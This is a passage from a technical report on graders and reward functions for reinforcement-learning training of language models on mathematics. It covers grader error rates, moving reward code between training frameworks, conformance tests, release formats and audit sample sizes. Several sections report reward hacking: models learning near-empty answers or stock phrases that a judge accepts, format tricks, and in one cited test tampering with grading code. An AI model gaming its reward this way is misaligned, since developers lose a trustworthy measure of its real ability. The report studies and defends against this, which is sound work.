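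The main results held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. With a perfect grader on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect grader on every second step. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally.

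### Lost signal and changed formats

Rule-based graders mostly make the opposite error. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took problems from four mathematics training sets and used GPT-4o to label whether each response matched the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000 labels, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators (kappa 0.93). The table shows the recall of three graders on responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last column is for WebInstruct-Verified, a general-science training set.

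| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

Precision was about 99% or higher on all four mathematics sets. The 86% average recall in Huang and colleagues' summary is for verl's grader, which mainly compares strings. The other two graders rejected about half as many correct answers. All three did worst on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four sets. Math-Verify's recall was also lower on responses from stronger models, partly because these models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

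A model can often avoid a false negative by changing its format. In the arithmetic experiment, Egashira and colleagues also tried a grader that rejected every response in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

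Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found something similar with a real grader, in which models learned to add a boxed answer so that Math-Verify would accept their responses. This raises the reward without improving the models' mathematics, as with the format gains in the previous section. A false negative rate measured before training may also overstate the rate for the trained model.

Changing the format doesn't help if the grader can't read any form of the answer, and it can't help until the model has produced at least one response that earns a reward. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based grader, sampled eight responses per problem, and had two language models recheck the verdicts. Early in training, the rule-based grader marked all eight responses wrong for about 50% of problems, while the language models did so for about 35%. About 15% of the problems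 therefore gave the model no reward to learn from, although it had solved each of them at least once.

Even random false negatives have this effect. If the model solves a hard problem 10% of the time, all eight responses are wrong in 43% of groups. A grader that rejects a random 20% of correct answers would increase the share of groups without a reward from 43% to 51%. The model has the most to learn from hard problems like this.

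Xu and colleagues chose difficult training problems and, in their main experiment, ones already known to produce false negatives. Their figures are therefore higher than a developer would find on a set with simple numerical answers. They also ran the audit of 226,000 rejected responses mentioned earlier, in which humans checked 200 of the responses that both language models had called correct and found only one mistake.

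### Rechecking rejected answers with a language model

TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rechecks only the responses that the rules reject. Xu and colleagues trained it on 159,000 examples. Using it to grade other models during their training made that training about 6% slower. The table compares the final scores of models trained with and without it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
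|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of problems that Xu and colleagues selected because their answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gain falls from 2.6 points to 0.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.8 to 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. TinyV is still useful because a model trained with it learns more from problems that the rules grade badly, but these results are weak evidence of a general improvement in mathematics.

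Huang and colleagues tested the same idea by combining Math-Verify with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model not specially trained as a grader. On DeepScaleR, the combination raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with different graders and averaged each trained model's scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Grader used in training | Average score |
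|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 41.0% |
| Math-Verify | 55.0% |
| Math-Verify and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3% |
| Math-Verify and the same model, fine-tuned as a grader | 55.6% |
| Math-Verify and general-verifier | 57.0% |

The hybrid raised the average score by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. The largest gain was on AIME24, from 15.3% to 20.4%, with 32 responses per problem. Each average comes from the best checkpoint of one run, so some of the difference could be luck. The result is more believable because a hybrid also helped on two other training sets. That hybrid used general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to grade. It raised the average by 1.9 points after training on Skywork-OR1, and the GPQA-Diamond score by 3.6 points after training on WebInstruct-Verified.

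Fine-tuning the small model made it a better grader on stored responses. Among answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But when it was used as part of the reward, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 steps while the reward according to GPT-4o fell. The model being trained had learned to give responses with almost no content, which the fine-tuned grader accepted. The best checkpoint from this training was only 0.6 points ahead of Math-Verify alone, and later checkpoints were much worse.

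The same grader did more harm in two other cases. On Skywork-OR1, the trained model's best average was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for Math-Verify alone. After training on general science, the model scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, below the untrained model's 36.4%.

Huang and colleagues then tested many graders on deliberately worthless answers to 471 problems. Most graders that write text before giving a verdict often accepted some kinds of these answers, in one case 77.9% of the time. Larger models generally did better but still accepted some. The xVerify models, which return only a verdict, accepted at most 1.1% of any of the six kinds in the main results.

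These tests don't reliably predict what happens in training. As a grader, the original R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted more than 20% of several kinds of worthless answer, yet Qwen2.5-7B didn't learn to exploit this when trained against it. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-7B wasn't capable enough to find the weakness. If so, a grader that is safe for one model may be unsafe for a stronger one or in a longer run.

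With xVerify-3B in the hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. This supports the advice to prefer graders that return only a verdict. But xVerify-3B is twice the size of the fine-tuned grader and had different training data, so the output format may not be the only reason for the close match.

### One model trained under three graders

How much the grader matters also depends on the kind of answers it checks. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three graders on two sets of problems. One set, DeepScaleR, consists mostly of competition problems with numerical answers. The other, the Principia Collection, has 248,748 synthetic problems with complex answers, such as sets and matrices. The table gives the average score on eight tests, which cover complex answers, multiple-choice questions and AIME problems. Before this training, the model scored 13.3%.

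| Grader used in training | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of grader changed the result by less than two points when the training problems had numerical answers, but by 22 points when they had complex ones. Training on complex answers with general-verifier left the model worse than before. The damage extended to problems with simple answers, such as those in AIME24, where the score fell from 12.5% to 5.5% with Math-Verify and to 0.4% with general-verifier, but rose to 22.7% with gpt-oss-120b.

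Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect grader can ruin training, because general-verifier had agreed with human labels on 82.7% of the 168 disputed pairs described earlier. That figure covers only disputed cases, so it is weak evidence of the grader's error rates on the training data. The fall in accuracy on AIME resembles the collapses caused by exploitable false positives, but the study doesn't compare the training reward with a trusted one, so the cause is uncertain.

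The comparison also favours gpt-oss-120b because the reference answers came from that model. The researchers took a majority vote over eight of its responses and used it to decide which responses were equivalent. It therefore graded answers against references that already reflected its own judgement. A shared preference for certain expressions can't explain the AIME gain, so the advantage seems real, but another grader of similar quality might have done less well on these references.

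General-verifier's results differ widely between the two studies. It worked well when Huang and colleagues used it to recheck answers that Math-Verify had rejected, and when Aggarwal and colleagues used it on numerical answers. Developers who want to reuse a grader therefore need to test it on the kind of answers in their own training set.

### How far the pattern extends

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found the same broad pattern: random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a model can reproduce cause plateaus or collapse. Errors tied to particular problems usually have a smaller effect, because the model can't trigger them by writing differently. In one study of programming tasks, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

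Wrong reference answers are also tied to particular problems, but they can teach the model mistakes. Researchers tested this by replacing references with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the references and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. The correction based on error rates didn't help, even with the true rates, and only rechecking the references did.

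Accuracy on stored responses roughly indicates whether a judge is good enough to train with. In one comparison, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Above that level, better accuracy may add little. xVerify is a much more accurate grader than Math-Verify, but beat it by only 0.8 points as a training reward.

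A single successful run doesn't prove that a judge is safe, either. In another study, the same judge led to collapse in five of ten MATH runs that differed only in random seed. Most of the judge's false positives were empty responses.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. Few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Some results from other families differ. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated fewer random grading errors than Qwen2.5-7B. But in a test where models could tamper with the grading code, it resisted doing so even after training on examples, while two Qwen models of similar size learned to do it.

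The remedies have been tested even less. Only seven of the studies tried a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of effects across studies, because the models, budgets and reference standards differ too much for effect sizes to be comparable.

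## Moving a reward function between training code and evaluation harnesses

Developers often copy grading code from one program to another. For example, nano-verl's *Implement Reward Function for Dataset*, a copy of the documentation for the training library verl, bases its reward for MATH problems on the grader in lm-evaluation-harness. A reward function is portable if it returns the same score for the same response wherever it runs.

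Even when a reward function is portable, a training gain may not transfer to a grader that training didn't use. For example, a portable string grader might reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. A model trained with it may learn to write 1/2 more often, but the resulting gain disappears under a numeric grader, which already accepted both forms.

### Five reward interfaces

Hugging Face's TRL and OpenRLHF are open training libraries. The verifiers library, from the AI company Prime Intellect, defines tasks and their scoring for both training and evaluation. OpenEnv is a library for building environments, the settings in which a model acts and earns rewards. The table gives the documented interfaces of these four libraries and verl as of late 2026.

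| Framework | What the reward function receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| verl | Name of the data source, text of one response, reference answer, extra fields | A number, or a record with a "score" field |
| TRL | Lists of prompts and responses, plus the dataset's other columns | A list of numbers, with None for samples to skip |
| OpenRLHF | Lists of full texts (prompt plus response), prompts and reference answers | Rewards, scores for filtering, and values to log |
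| verifiers v1 | A trace of every message and tool call | A number |
| OpenEnv | The model's action and the resulting observation | A number |

The same Python function can't work with all five. TRL matches the function's arguments to dataset column names, according to Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*. Renaming a column can therefore break the function. In OpenEnv, the environment computes the reward itself, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*. A harness therefore has to rebuild the action and observation before it can grade a stored response.

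Interfaces also change within a framework. Older `verifiers` environments pass the response and reference answer as separate arguments, but Prime Intellect's *Overview* recommends version 1, which uses traces, for all new environments.

### Which text the grader reads

OpenRLHF passes the prompt and response to the reward function as one text, so an extraction rule can take text from the prompt instead of the response. For example, the DAPO-Math prompt includes an instruction to end with a line beginning "Answer:". A rule that takes the first "Answer:" would match this instruction. Taking the last one works unless the response omits the line, in which case the rule returns the placeholder from the prompt and the log shows a wrong answer instead of a missing one. The version of math_dapo in *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* searches only the last 300 characters, which would usually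 hide this mistake.

Reward functions differ in whether they check the reasoning. In TRL, `accuracy_reward` checks the whole response, and `reasoning_accuracy_reward` checks only the text after the last end-of-reasoning marker. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* gives an example in which the reasoning contains the correct boxed answer but the text after the marker contains no answer. `reasoning_accuracy_reward` returns 0 for this response, while `accuracy_reward` would probably return 1.

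The basic reward manager in verl removes special tokens when it converts the model's output to text. If a model's tokenizer treats the end-of-reasoning marker as a special token, the text passed to the grader no longer marks where the reasoning ends. *Reward Loop*, by Ding, adds that verl's default managers grade only the last output when a run produces several. An agent that gives its answer and then writes a closing message could therefore get no credit. Prime Intellect explains that the trace in verifiers holds the whole conversation, so the developer has to choose which message to grade.

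The prompt's answer-format instructions have to move with the grader. The GSM8K reward in nano-verl's example looks for the answer after `####`. A harness that copies this grader but asks for a boxed answer will reject nearly every correct answer.

### Time limits and crashes

Algebraic comparisons can run for a very long time on strange inputs, so graders need a time limit. In verl's basic manager, an optional limit stops a slow comparison and gives the response a reward of 0. The limit has no effect outside the program's main thread. Even where it works, verdicts can differ between machines, because a comparison that finishes with 4 parallel workers may time out when 40 share the same processor.

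Xin's audit ran each comparison in its own process, with a five-second limit, and recorded crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. Otherwise, a grader that crashed on every wrong answer would seem to have a false positive rate of zero. Xin defines coverage as the share of inputs on which a grader returns a verdict. The chained grader's acceptance rate on equivalent pairs is 87.3% if crashes count as rejections and 100% if the harness drops them.

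Open-R1, Hugging Face's reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, used to give a reward of 1 when its grader couldn't parse the reference answer. The parser recognised only LaTeX references, so if the reference was a plain "6", any response could earn the reward, right or wrong. *Fix accuracy reward for math* (lewtun, 2025) made the parser accept plain numbers, replaced the default of 1 with None so that training skips the sample, and corrected the order in which the code passed the two answers to Math-Verify.

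The old default of awarding 1 when the grader can't parse the reference would do more damage in an evaluation than in training. In GRPO, a group in which every response earns 1 gives the model nothing to learn from, so those problems mostly waste computation and inflate the reward curve. In an evaluation, they would inflate the score. If a model solves 60% of problems and the grader can't parse 10% of the references, the old default would give a score of about 64%. Counting those problems as wrong would give 54%, and leaving them out would give 60%.

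### Bonuses and the scale of the reward

Many reward functions measure more than whether the answer is correct. nano-verl's GSM8K example gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. In an older verifiers example from Prime Intellect, a correct answer earns 1 and the right format earns another 0.2. TRL has a reward that also depends on length. With its default settings, a correct response at half the maximum length earns 0.75 and a wrong one of the same length earns −0.75.

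If 60% of a model's responses are correct and well formatted, 30% are wrong but well formatted, and 10% are wrong and badly formatted, its accuracy is 60%. The average reward is 0.63 under the GSM8K rule and 0.78 under the verifiers example. Under TRL's length-based reward, it is 0.15 if every response is half the maximum length. A harness that reports the average reward as accuracy would be wrong in all three cases.

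GRPO's normalization cancels a uniform change in reward scale, but it can magnify a small bonus. If a group of four responses contains no correct answer and two of them receive a format bonus of 0.1, GRPO divides by a standard deviation of 0.05. The two well-formatted responses then get an advantage of +1, the same advantage correct responses get when half of a group is correct.

OpenRLHF can change the reward after the function returns it, so the function's code doesn't fully determine the reward. If a response hits the token limit, OpenRLHF multiplies its reward by a truncation setting when that setting is between 0 and 1, and replaces the reward with the setting when it is negative. With a setting of −0.5, a correct but truncated response gets a lower reward than a complete wrong one.

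A reward can also end up on the wrong scale when a judge assigns it. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, the tutorial on rewards in OpenEnv, has an example in which a judge is prompted for a rating from 0 to 10 and, according to a code comment, the result is then clamped to between 0 and 1. If the code does that, every rating from 1 to 10 becomes 1. Dividing by 10 first would preserve the differences.

### How an update changed one MATH-500 verdict

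Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, studied early exit (stopping a model's reasoning early to save tokens). They generated responses from two models on three mathematics benchmarks, with three seeds each, and averaged the scores of the 18 sets. Complete responses scored 82.55% in their stored results and 82.94% when they regraded the same responses with the current grader.

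One MATH-500 problem accounts for 0.33 of the 0.39 points. The models' answer differed from the reference only in the order of two terms in a sum. The older grader rejected it, but the current one accepts it. Each MATH-500 set had 100 problems, so this change moved the scores of six sets by one point each. The other 0.06 points come from a response that hit the token limit and is marked wrong in the stored results but not in the regrading.

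The main conclusion holds. Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 rules that stop the reasoning once the model keeps giving the same answer. Among the rules that saved at least 10% of the tokens, even the most accurate lost 2.66 points of accuracy, well over the 1-point limit the team had set in advance.

The same grading difference could hide a smaller effect. DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, lost only 0.33 points at the setting Mo and colleagues selected for the same 1-point limit. They measured this loss from a baseline of 82.88%, which uses the newer verdict on the MATH-500 problem. Measured from the stored baseline of 82.55%, the loss would have been zero.

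They also found a more dangerous fault in the installation. If the main grader was missing, their code switched to a simple numeric comparison that rejected 0.5 when the correct answer was written as 1/2. This lowered the measured accuracy without any warning. The code now stops with an error if the grader is missing.

### Why pinning one package is not enough

The main grader that Mo and colleagues use needs version 4.7.2 of ANTLR, a parsing library, because the grader's LaTeX parser fails with newer versions. Xin used version 4.13.2 and warns that graders behave differently with different ANTLR versions. A Python environment can hold only one version of a package, so comparing these graders as published requires separate environments.

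The software around a grader can change quickly. The package page for Prime Intellect's library, *verifiers 0.4.1* (Brown, 2026), lists six numbered releases between July 10 and November 3, 2026. Version 0.4.1 requires Math-Verify 0.8.0 or later, so two people who install it months apart may get different graders.

Prime Intellect's hub for sharing environments lets users install a fixed version and computes a hash (a short code that identifies the exact contents) for each upload. The hash covers the package but not the libraries it depends on. The template in the older guide lists SymPy without a version, although the guide recommends pinning versions. A lock file covers the libraries too, because it records the exact version of every installed package.

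Pinning a grader also preserves its mistakes. If Mo and colleagues had pinned the older grader, it would still reject the reordered sum. Developers should therefore update a grader, but only after re-scoring stored responses with both versions and checking every changed verdict.

### One grader with thin adapters

A grader is easier to move if the code that decides whether an answer is correct is separate from the code that connects the grader to a framework. In the pseudocode below, the core function returns a verdict, the extracted answer, an error status and a version.

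```python
def grade(response, reference):
    ref = parse_or_none(reference)
    if ref is None:
        return Grade(None, None, "bad reference", VERSION)
    answer = None
    try:
        answer = extract(final_part(response))
        if answer is None:
            return Grade(False, None, "no answer", VERSION)
        same = run_with_limit(equivalent, ref, answer, seconds=5)
        return Grade(same, answer, "ok", VERSION)
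    except TimeoutError:
        return Grade(None, answer, "timeout", VERSION)
    except Exception:
        return Grade(None, answer, "crash", VERSION)

def points(g):
    if g.status == "bad reference":
        raise ValueError("repair or remove this problem")
    return 1.0 if g.verdict else 0.0
```

`VERSION` should name the grader, its extraction settings and the versions of its main libraries. An evaluation harness can call `grade` directly and store the whole result. Each training framework needs only a few more lines of code.

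```python
# verl
def compute_score(data_source, solution_str, ground_truth, extra_info=None):
    g = grade(solution_str, ground_truth)
    return {"score": points(g), "status": g.status}

# TRL
def trl_reward(completions, solution, **kwargs):
    return [points(grade(c[0]["content"], s))
            for c, s in zip(completions, solution)]

# OpenRLHF
def reward_func(queries, prompts, labels):
    r = torch.tensor([points(grade(cut_prompt(q, p), y))
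                      for q, p, y in zip(queries, prompts, labels)])
    return {"rewards": r, "scores": r, "extra_logs": {}}

# verifiers v1, inside the task class
@vf.reward
async def correct(self, trace):
    return points(grade(final_reply(trace), reference_of(self)))

# OpenEnv
class MathRubric(Rubric):
    def forward(self, action, observation):
        return points(grade(action.message, self.reference))
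```

`cut_prompt` should stop with an error if the text doesn't begin with exactly the expected prompt. The OpenEnv adapter keeps the reference answer in the rubric rather than in the observation, because the model may be able to see the observation.

The `points` function treats a bad reference differently from a crash. The model has no influence over the reference, so the developer can safely exclude that question for every model. But a response can cause a crash or timeout, and if training skipped such responses, a model could avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by writing something the grader can't process. A reward of 0 removes that incentive but also penalizes some correct answers, so developers should track how often grading fails.

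The grader should also enforce its own time limit. When verl's basic manager stops a slow comparison, it records a reward of 0 but no status. The list of statuses is then shorter than the list of responses, so statuses can't be reliably matched to responses.

### Testing a moved grader

A conformance test checks that a moved grader still behaves as before. It consists of stored responses and references, each with the expected verdict, extracted answer and status. Rewrites that are equivalent by construction are a cheap source of correct answers. The set also needs wrong answers and the cases that break adapters:

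- a correct box in the reasoning with no final answer
- a prompt that contains an example answer
- a response cut off by the token limit
- a reference written as a plain number
- an expression slow enough to reach the time limit

Developers should run these cases through the whole framework, because calling `grade` alone would miss a fault in the adapter.

Another simple test is to give the grader each reference answer as though it were the model's response. Xin cites a published result in which a standard harness accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers.

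Handwritten cases rarely catch an unexpected fault. If a new version changes the verdict on 1 in 500 problems, a random set of n problems reveals the change with probability

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^n$$

This is about 10% for 50 problems, and reaching 95% takes about 1,500 problems. Re-scoring a large collection of stored responses is therefore a useful addition, and it takes little compute because no model has to run again.

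The comparison should cover individual verdicts as well as the average score. Mo and colleagues supply a script that checks whether 0.5 matches 1/2 and whether the regraded average is still 82.94%. These checks would catch a missing grader, but not two changes whose effects on the average cancel out.

### Comparing training and evaluation graders

A grader that passes every test may still reward something other than better mathematics. To find out whether a gain transfers, researchers can train copies of one model with different graders, then score every copy with every grader. The numbers in this table are invented percentage scores on the same problems. The last column shows the percentage of answers that careful human checkers judged correct.

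| Grader used in training | Scored by string grader | Scored by algebra grader | Scored by judge | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 52 | 68 | 73 | 70 |
| String grader | 74 | 75 | 78 | 75 |
| Algebra grader | 66 | 78 | 81 | 78 |
| Judge | 60 | 71 | 92 | 71 |

Each column compares models under one grader, so a gain is a model's score minus the untrained model's score in the same column. Scores within a row differ mainly because some graders are stricter than others. Subtracting the untrained model's 52 under a different grader from another model's 78 under the algebra grader would mix the effect of training with the difference in strictness.

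Let G<sub>ij</sub> be the gain of the model trained with grader i when grader j scores it. With m graders, the extra gain that a model shows under its own training grader is

$$F_i = G_{ii}-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\ne i}G_{ij}$$

The model trained with the string grader gained 22 points under that grader, 7 under the algebra grader and 5 under the judge, so F is 22 − 6 = 16. For the judge-trained model, F is 19 − 5.5 = 13.5. For the algebra-trained model, it is 10 − 11 = −1, so its gain transfers fully.

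The two large values have different causes. Before training, the string grader gave a much lower score than the other graders. After training with it, all three give nearly the same score, which suggests that the model learned to write correct answers in a form the string grader accepts. Training with the judge instead widened the gap between the judge and the algebra grader from 5 points to 21. The model may have learned to write wrong answers that the judge marks correct, or correct answers that the algebra grader can't parse. Here the human check shows that the first happened, since only 71% of the model's answers are correct.

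Gains of one or two points in such a table may be noise, and one training run per row isn't enough to separate the effect of the grader from luck. The full table also takes a lot of compute, because every row needs its own training. A researcher with a single trained model can still fill in two rows, the untrained model and the trained one, by re-scoring stored responses.

Sang and colleagues' CRISP results amount to two such rows, with the change for Qwen3-8B ranging from +66.4 to −3.4 points depending on the grader. Grader D removed most of the apparent loss by also running Math-Verify on "Answer:" lines. The researchers had also used this grader during training to validate the model and filter responses. Its more favourable result is probably still the fairer one, because it accepts the format that the prompt requested. A difference between training and evaluation graders is therefore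 a reason to read the disputed responses, but it doesn't by itself prove that the model exploited a weakness.

Gupta and Joshi cite studies in which gains did not transfer. In one, researchers trained a model with a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the model's responses. In another, models were trained on logic problems that required a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right. The trained models often listed the labels without finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard problems. An evaluation that used the same checker would have counted these responses as successes.

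### Should training and evaluation share a grader?

Hugging Face's OpenEnv tutorial recommends using the same rubric for training and evaluation, so that a project has a single definition of a good response. The evaluation then measures what the developers trained for. An outside team that gets a lower score with the same portable grader can rule out the grader as the cause and look at the prompt or the token limit instead. Without a portable grader, the team can't tell whether a gain failed to reproduce because the model was no better or because the grader had changed.

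The main objection to sharing a grader is that every project using it inherits its mistakes. If many projects had copied Open-R1's old default, each would have rewarded wrong answers to problems whose reference answer was a plain number. Training makes the problem worse because it favours whatever the grader accepts. If the same grader produces the final score, a model that has learned to exploit it appears to have improved.

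Using an independent evaluation grader only partly addresses this objection. The grader exposes a weakness that the model exploited in training if it doesn't share that weakness. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge that supplied its reward accepted them. A rule-based grader would have rejected all of these outputs.

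A second judge might have been fooled too. In the same survey, single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Newer judges may resist such tricks better, but using a model from another company doesn't make a grader independent if the same tricks fool both.

Some errors remain even when training and evaluation use very different graders. Both graders compare the response with the same reference answer, so if that answer is wrong, both can give the wrong score. If developers choose checkpoints by the evaluation grader's score, they also begin to fit the model to that grader. An independent grader can reveal a problem only after training has caused it.

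For most projects, it is therefore best to make the training grader portable and report its score alongside one from a different kind of grader that had no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint. For a model trained with Math-Verify, the second grader could be a judge with a measured false positive rate. For a model trained with a judge, it could be a rule-based grader used on problems with simple answers. People should then check a sample of the responses on which the two graders disagree, and a smaller sample of those that both accept, since both can make the same mistake.

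## Releasing scripts, outputs and judge labels with a result

Readers can regrade a model's stored responses on a laptop. If only the score is published, they must run the model again, which will produce different responses. The table lists what a complete release contains and why each item is useful.

| Released item | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and raw responses, with the reasoning | Apply any other grader and read the disputed cases |
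| Extracted answers | Tell an extraction error from a failed equivalence check |
| A verdict on each response | Recompute the score and its standard error, and compare two models problem by problem |
| The judge's prompt, version, settings and raw output | Check how the harness parsed the judge's verdicts, and rerun the judge while it is still available |
| Reference answers, with a log of corrections | See which verdicts change when the answer key changes |
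| Pinned grading code | Reproduce each verdict |
| A script that regenerates every reported number | See which responses the researchers dropped and how they averaged the rest |

Readers can recompute an average from the verdicts alone, but they can't regrade the responses unless those are released too. Regrading the responses gives them a new score, and they need the original verdicts to see why it differs from the published one.

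### A record for one response

The record below holds one response to the coin problem. All its values are invented.

```json
{
  "run_id": "coin-demo-01",
  "problem_id": "p017",
  "sample": 3,
  "seed": 1003,
  "prompt": "Find the probability of at least two heads ...",
  "reference": "1/2",
  "reference_log": [
    {"old": "3/8", "new": "1/2", "date": "2026-11-02",
     "reason": "left out the case of three heads"}
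  ],
  "response": "There are eight outcomes ... \\boxed{0.5}",
  "reasoning_ends_at": 1874,
  "stop_reason": "finished",
  "output_tokens": 612,
  "verdicts": [
    {"grader": "string-2.1", "extracted": "0.5",
     "status": "ok", "correct": false},
    {"grader": "algebra-0.9", "extracted": "0.5",
     "status": "ok", "correct": true},
    {"grader": "judge-a", "prompt_hash": "5e1c...",
     "raw_output": "Correct", "status": "ok", "correct": true}
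  ],
  "human_labels": [
    {"reader": "R1", "saw_reference": false, "answer": "0.5"}
  ]
}
```

The field `reasoning_ends_at` gives the character position where the reasoning stops, so a grader that reads only the final passage can find it even if another program has deleted the end-of-reasoning marker. Each grader has its own entry under `verdicts`, so a new grader never overwrites an old verdict. The `status` field distinguishes a rejection from a crash or a timeout. The human label records the answer that the reader found in the response, and a script later compares that answer with the reference.

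Settings that apply to every response belong in one file for the whole run. These include a hash of the model's weights, the inference engine and its version, the sampling settings, the token limit and the lock file for the grading code.

Many existing formats require much less. In NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format*, each line of the results file must have a problem number and a reward. The expected answer, the response and the extracted answer are optional, so a valid file can be useless for regrading.

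### Labelling responses by hand

When two graders disagree about a stored response, someone has to decide what the model answered. Hasan and Lwowski developed a protocol for this in their audit of image benchmarks, whose fallback rules moved some scores by more than 20 points. It has six steps:

1. They chose 130 responses to MMAD questions from the two models that often failed to give an option letter. For each model they took 55 responses that the parser couldn't read and 10 that it could.
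2. They prepared a record of each response that showed only the question, the options and the full response. It left out the reference answer and every grader's verdict.
3. A reader gave each response one label. The label was an option letter if the model had committed to that option, in a letter or in words. It was NONE if the model never committed, and MULTIPLE if it contradicted itself.
4. Two people did the labelling, one of the researchers and one person who didn't know the hypothesis. Both labelled the same 40 responses and agreed on 38 of them, a kappa of 0.91.
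5. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 130 responses with the same instructions and the same information. It matched the human label on 127 of them, a kappa of 0.956.
6. The researchers matched the labels to the reference answers and counted how often each grader gave credit for an answer the model never gave, or refused credit for a correct one.

Hiding the reference answer matters because a reader who knows it is 1/2 is more likely to find 1/2 in a rambling response. Hiding the grader's verdicts stops readers from deferring to the grader they are supposed to check.

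The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a good reason to let it label the rest of the unparsed responses. But the sample is small. With 127 matches out of 130, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is 93.4% to 99.2%. MMAD is also an easy case, because the questions in this test had only two options. On 60 responses from PMC-VQA, whose questions usually have four options, kappa fell to 0.84. Most of the disagreements there were between NONE and MULTIPLE, which the researchers treat the same when calculating a grader's errors.

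For mathematics, the protocol would have the reader write down the model's final answer instead of choosing a letter. Someone, ideally a different person, would then check separately whether that answer equals the reference. Hasan and Lwowski estimate that their version takes about one person-day per benchmark. Long reasoning traces would take more time.

### How many labels an audit needs

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, a simple random sample needs about

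$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

labels. For a 5% error rate and a margin of 2 points, this is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or 457 labels. A margin of 1 point needs 1,825. If the run contains only 500 responses in total, 239 labels are enough for the 2-point margin, because the sample then covers almost half of them.

The 457 labeled responses must all be correct ones to estimate a judge's false negative rate, and all wrong ones to estimate its false positive rate. If the model solves 80% of the problems, the researcher must label about 571 random responses to find 457 correct ones and about 2,285 to find 457 wrong ones. If the model solves 95%, finding 457 wrong ones takes more than 9,000 labels. This may be one reason why studies report judges' false positive rates less often than their overall accuracy.

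The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but they are correlated when the sample includes several responses to one problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between grading failures on eight responses to the same problem, though part of it may come from the problems' difficulty. At that correlation, eight labels on one problem provide only about as much information as 1.7 independent labels. Labeling one response to each of many problems is better.

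Sampling more heavily where two graders disagree makes the labels go further. Suppose a run has 5,000 responses and the main grader disagrees with a second one on 400 of them. A researcher labels 150 of these 400 and 150 of the other 4,600. The main grader turns out to be wrong on 90 of the 150 disputed responses and on none of the undisputed ones. The estimate weights each group by its size:

$$\hat e=\frac{400}{5000}\times\frac{90}{150}+\frac{4600}{5000}\times\frac{0}{150}=4.8\%$$

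Sampling error in the disputed group could shift the estimate by about 0.6 points either way. The 150 undisputed responses checked had no errors, so by the rule of three, the error rate in that group is probably below 3/150, or 2%, which could raise the total by as much as 1.8 points. The grader's error rate is therefore probably between about 4% and 7%. A simple random sample of 300 would give a range about 5 points wide instead of 3.

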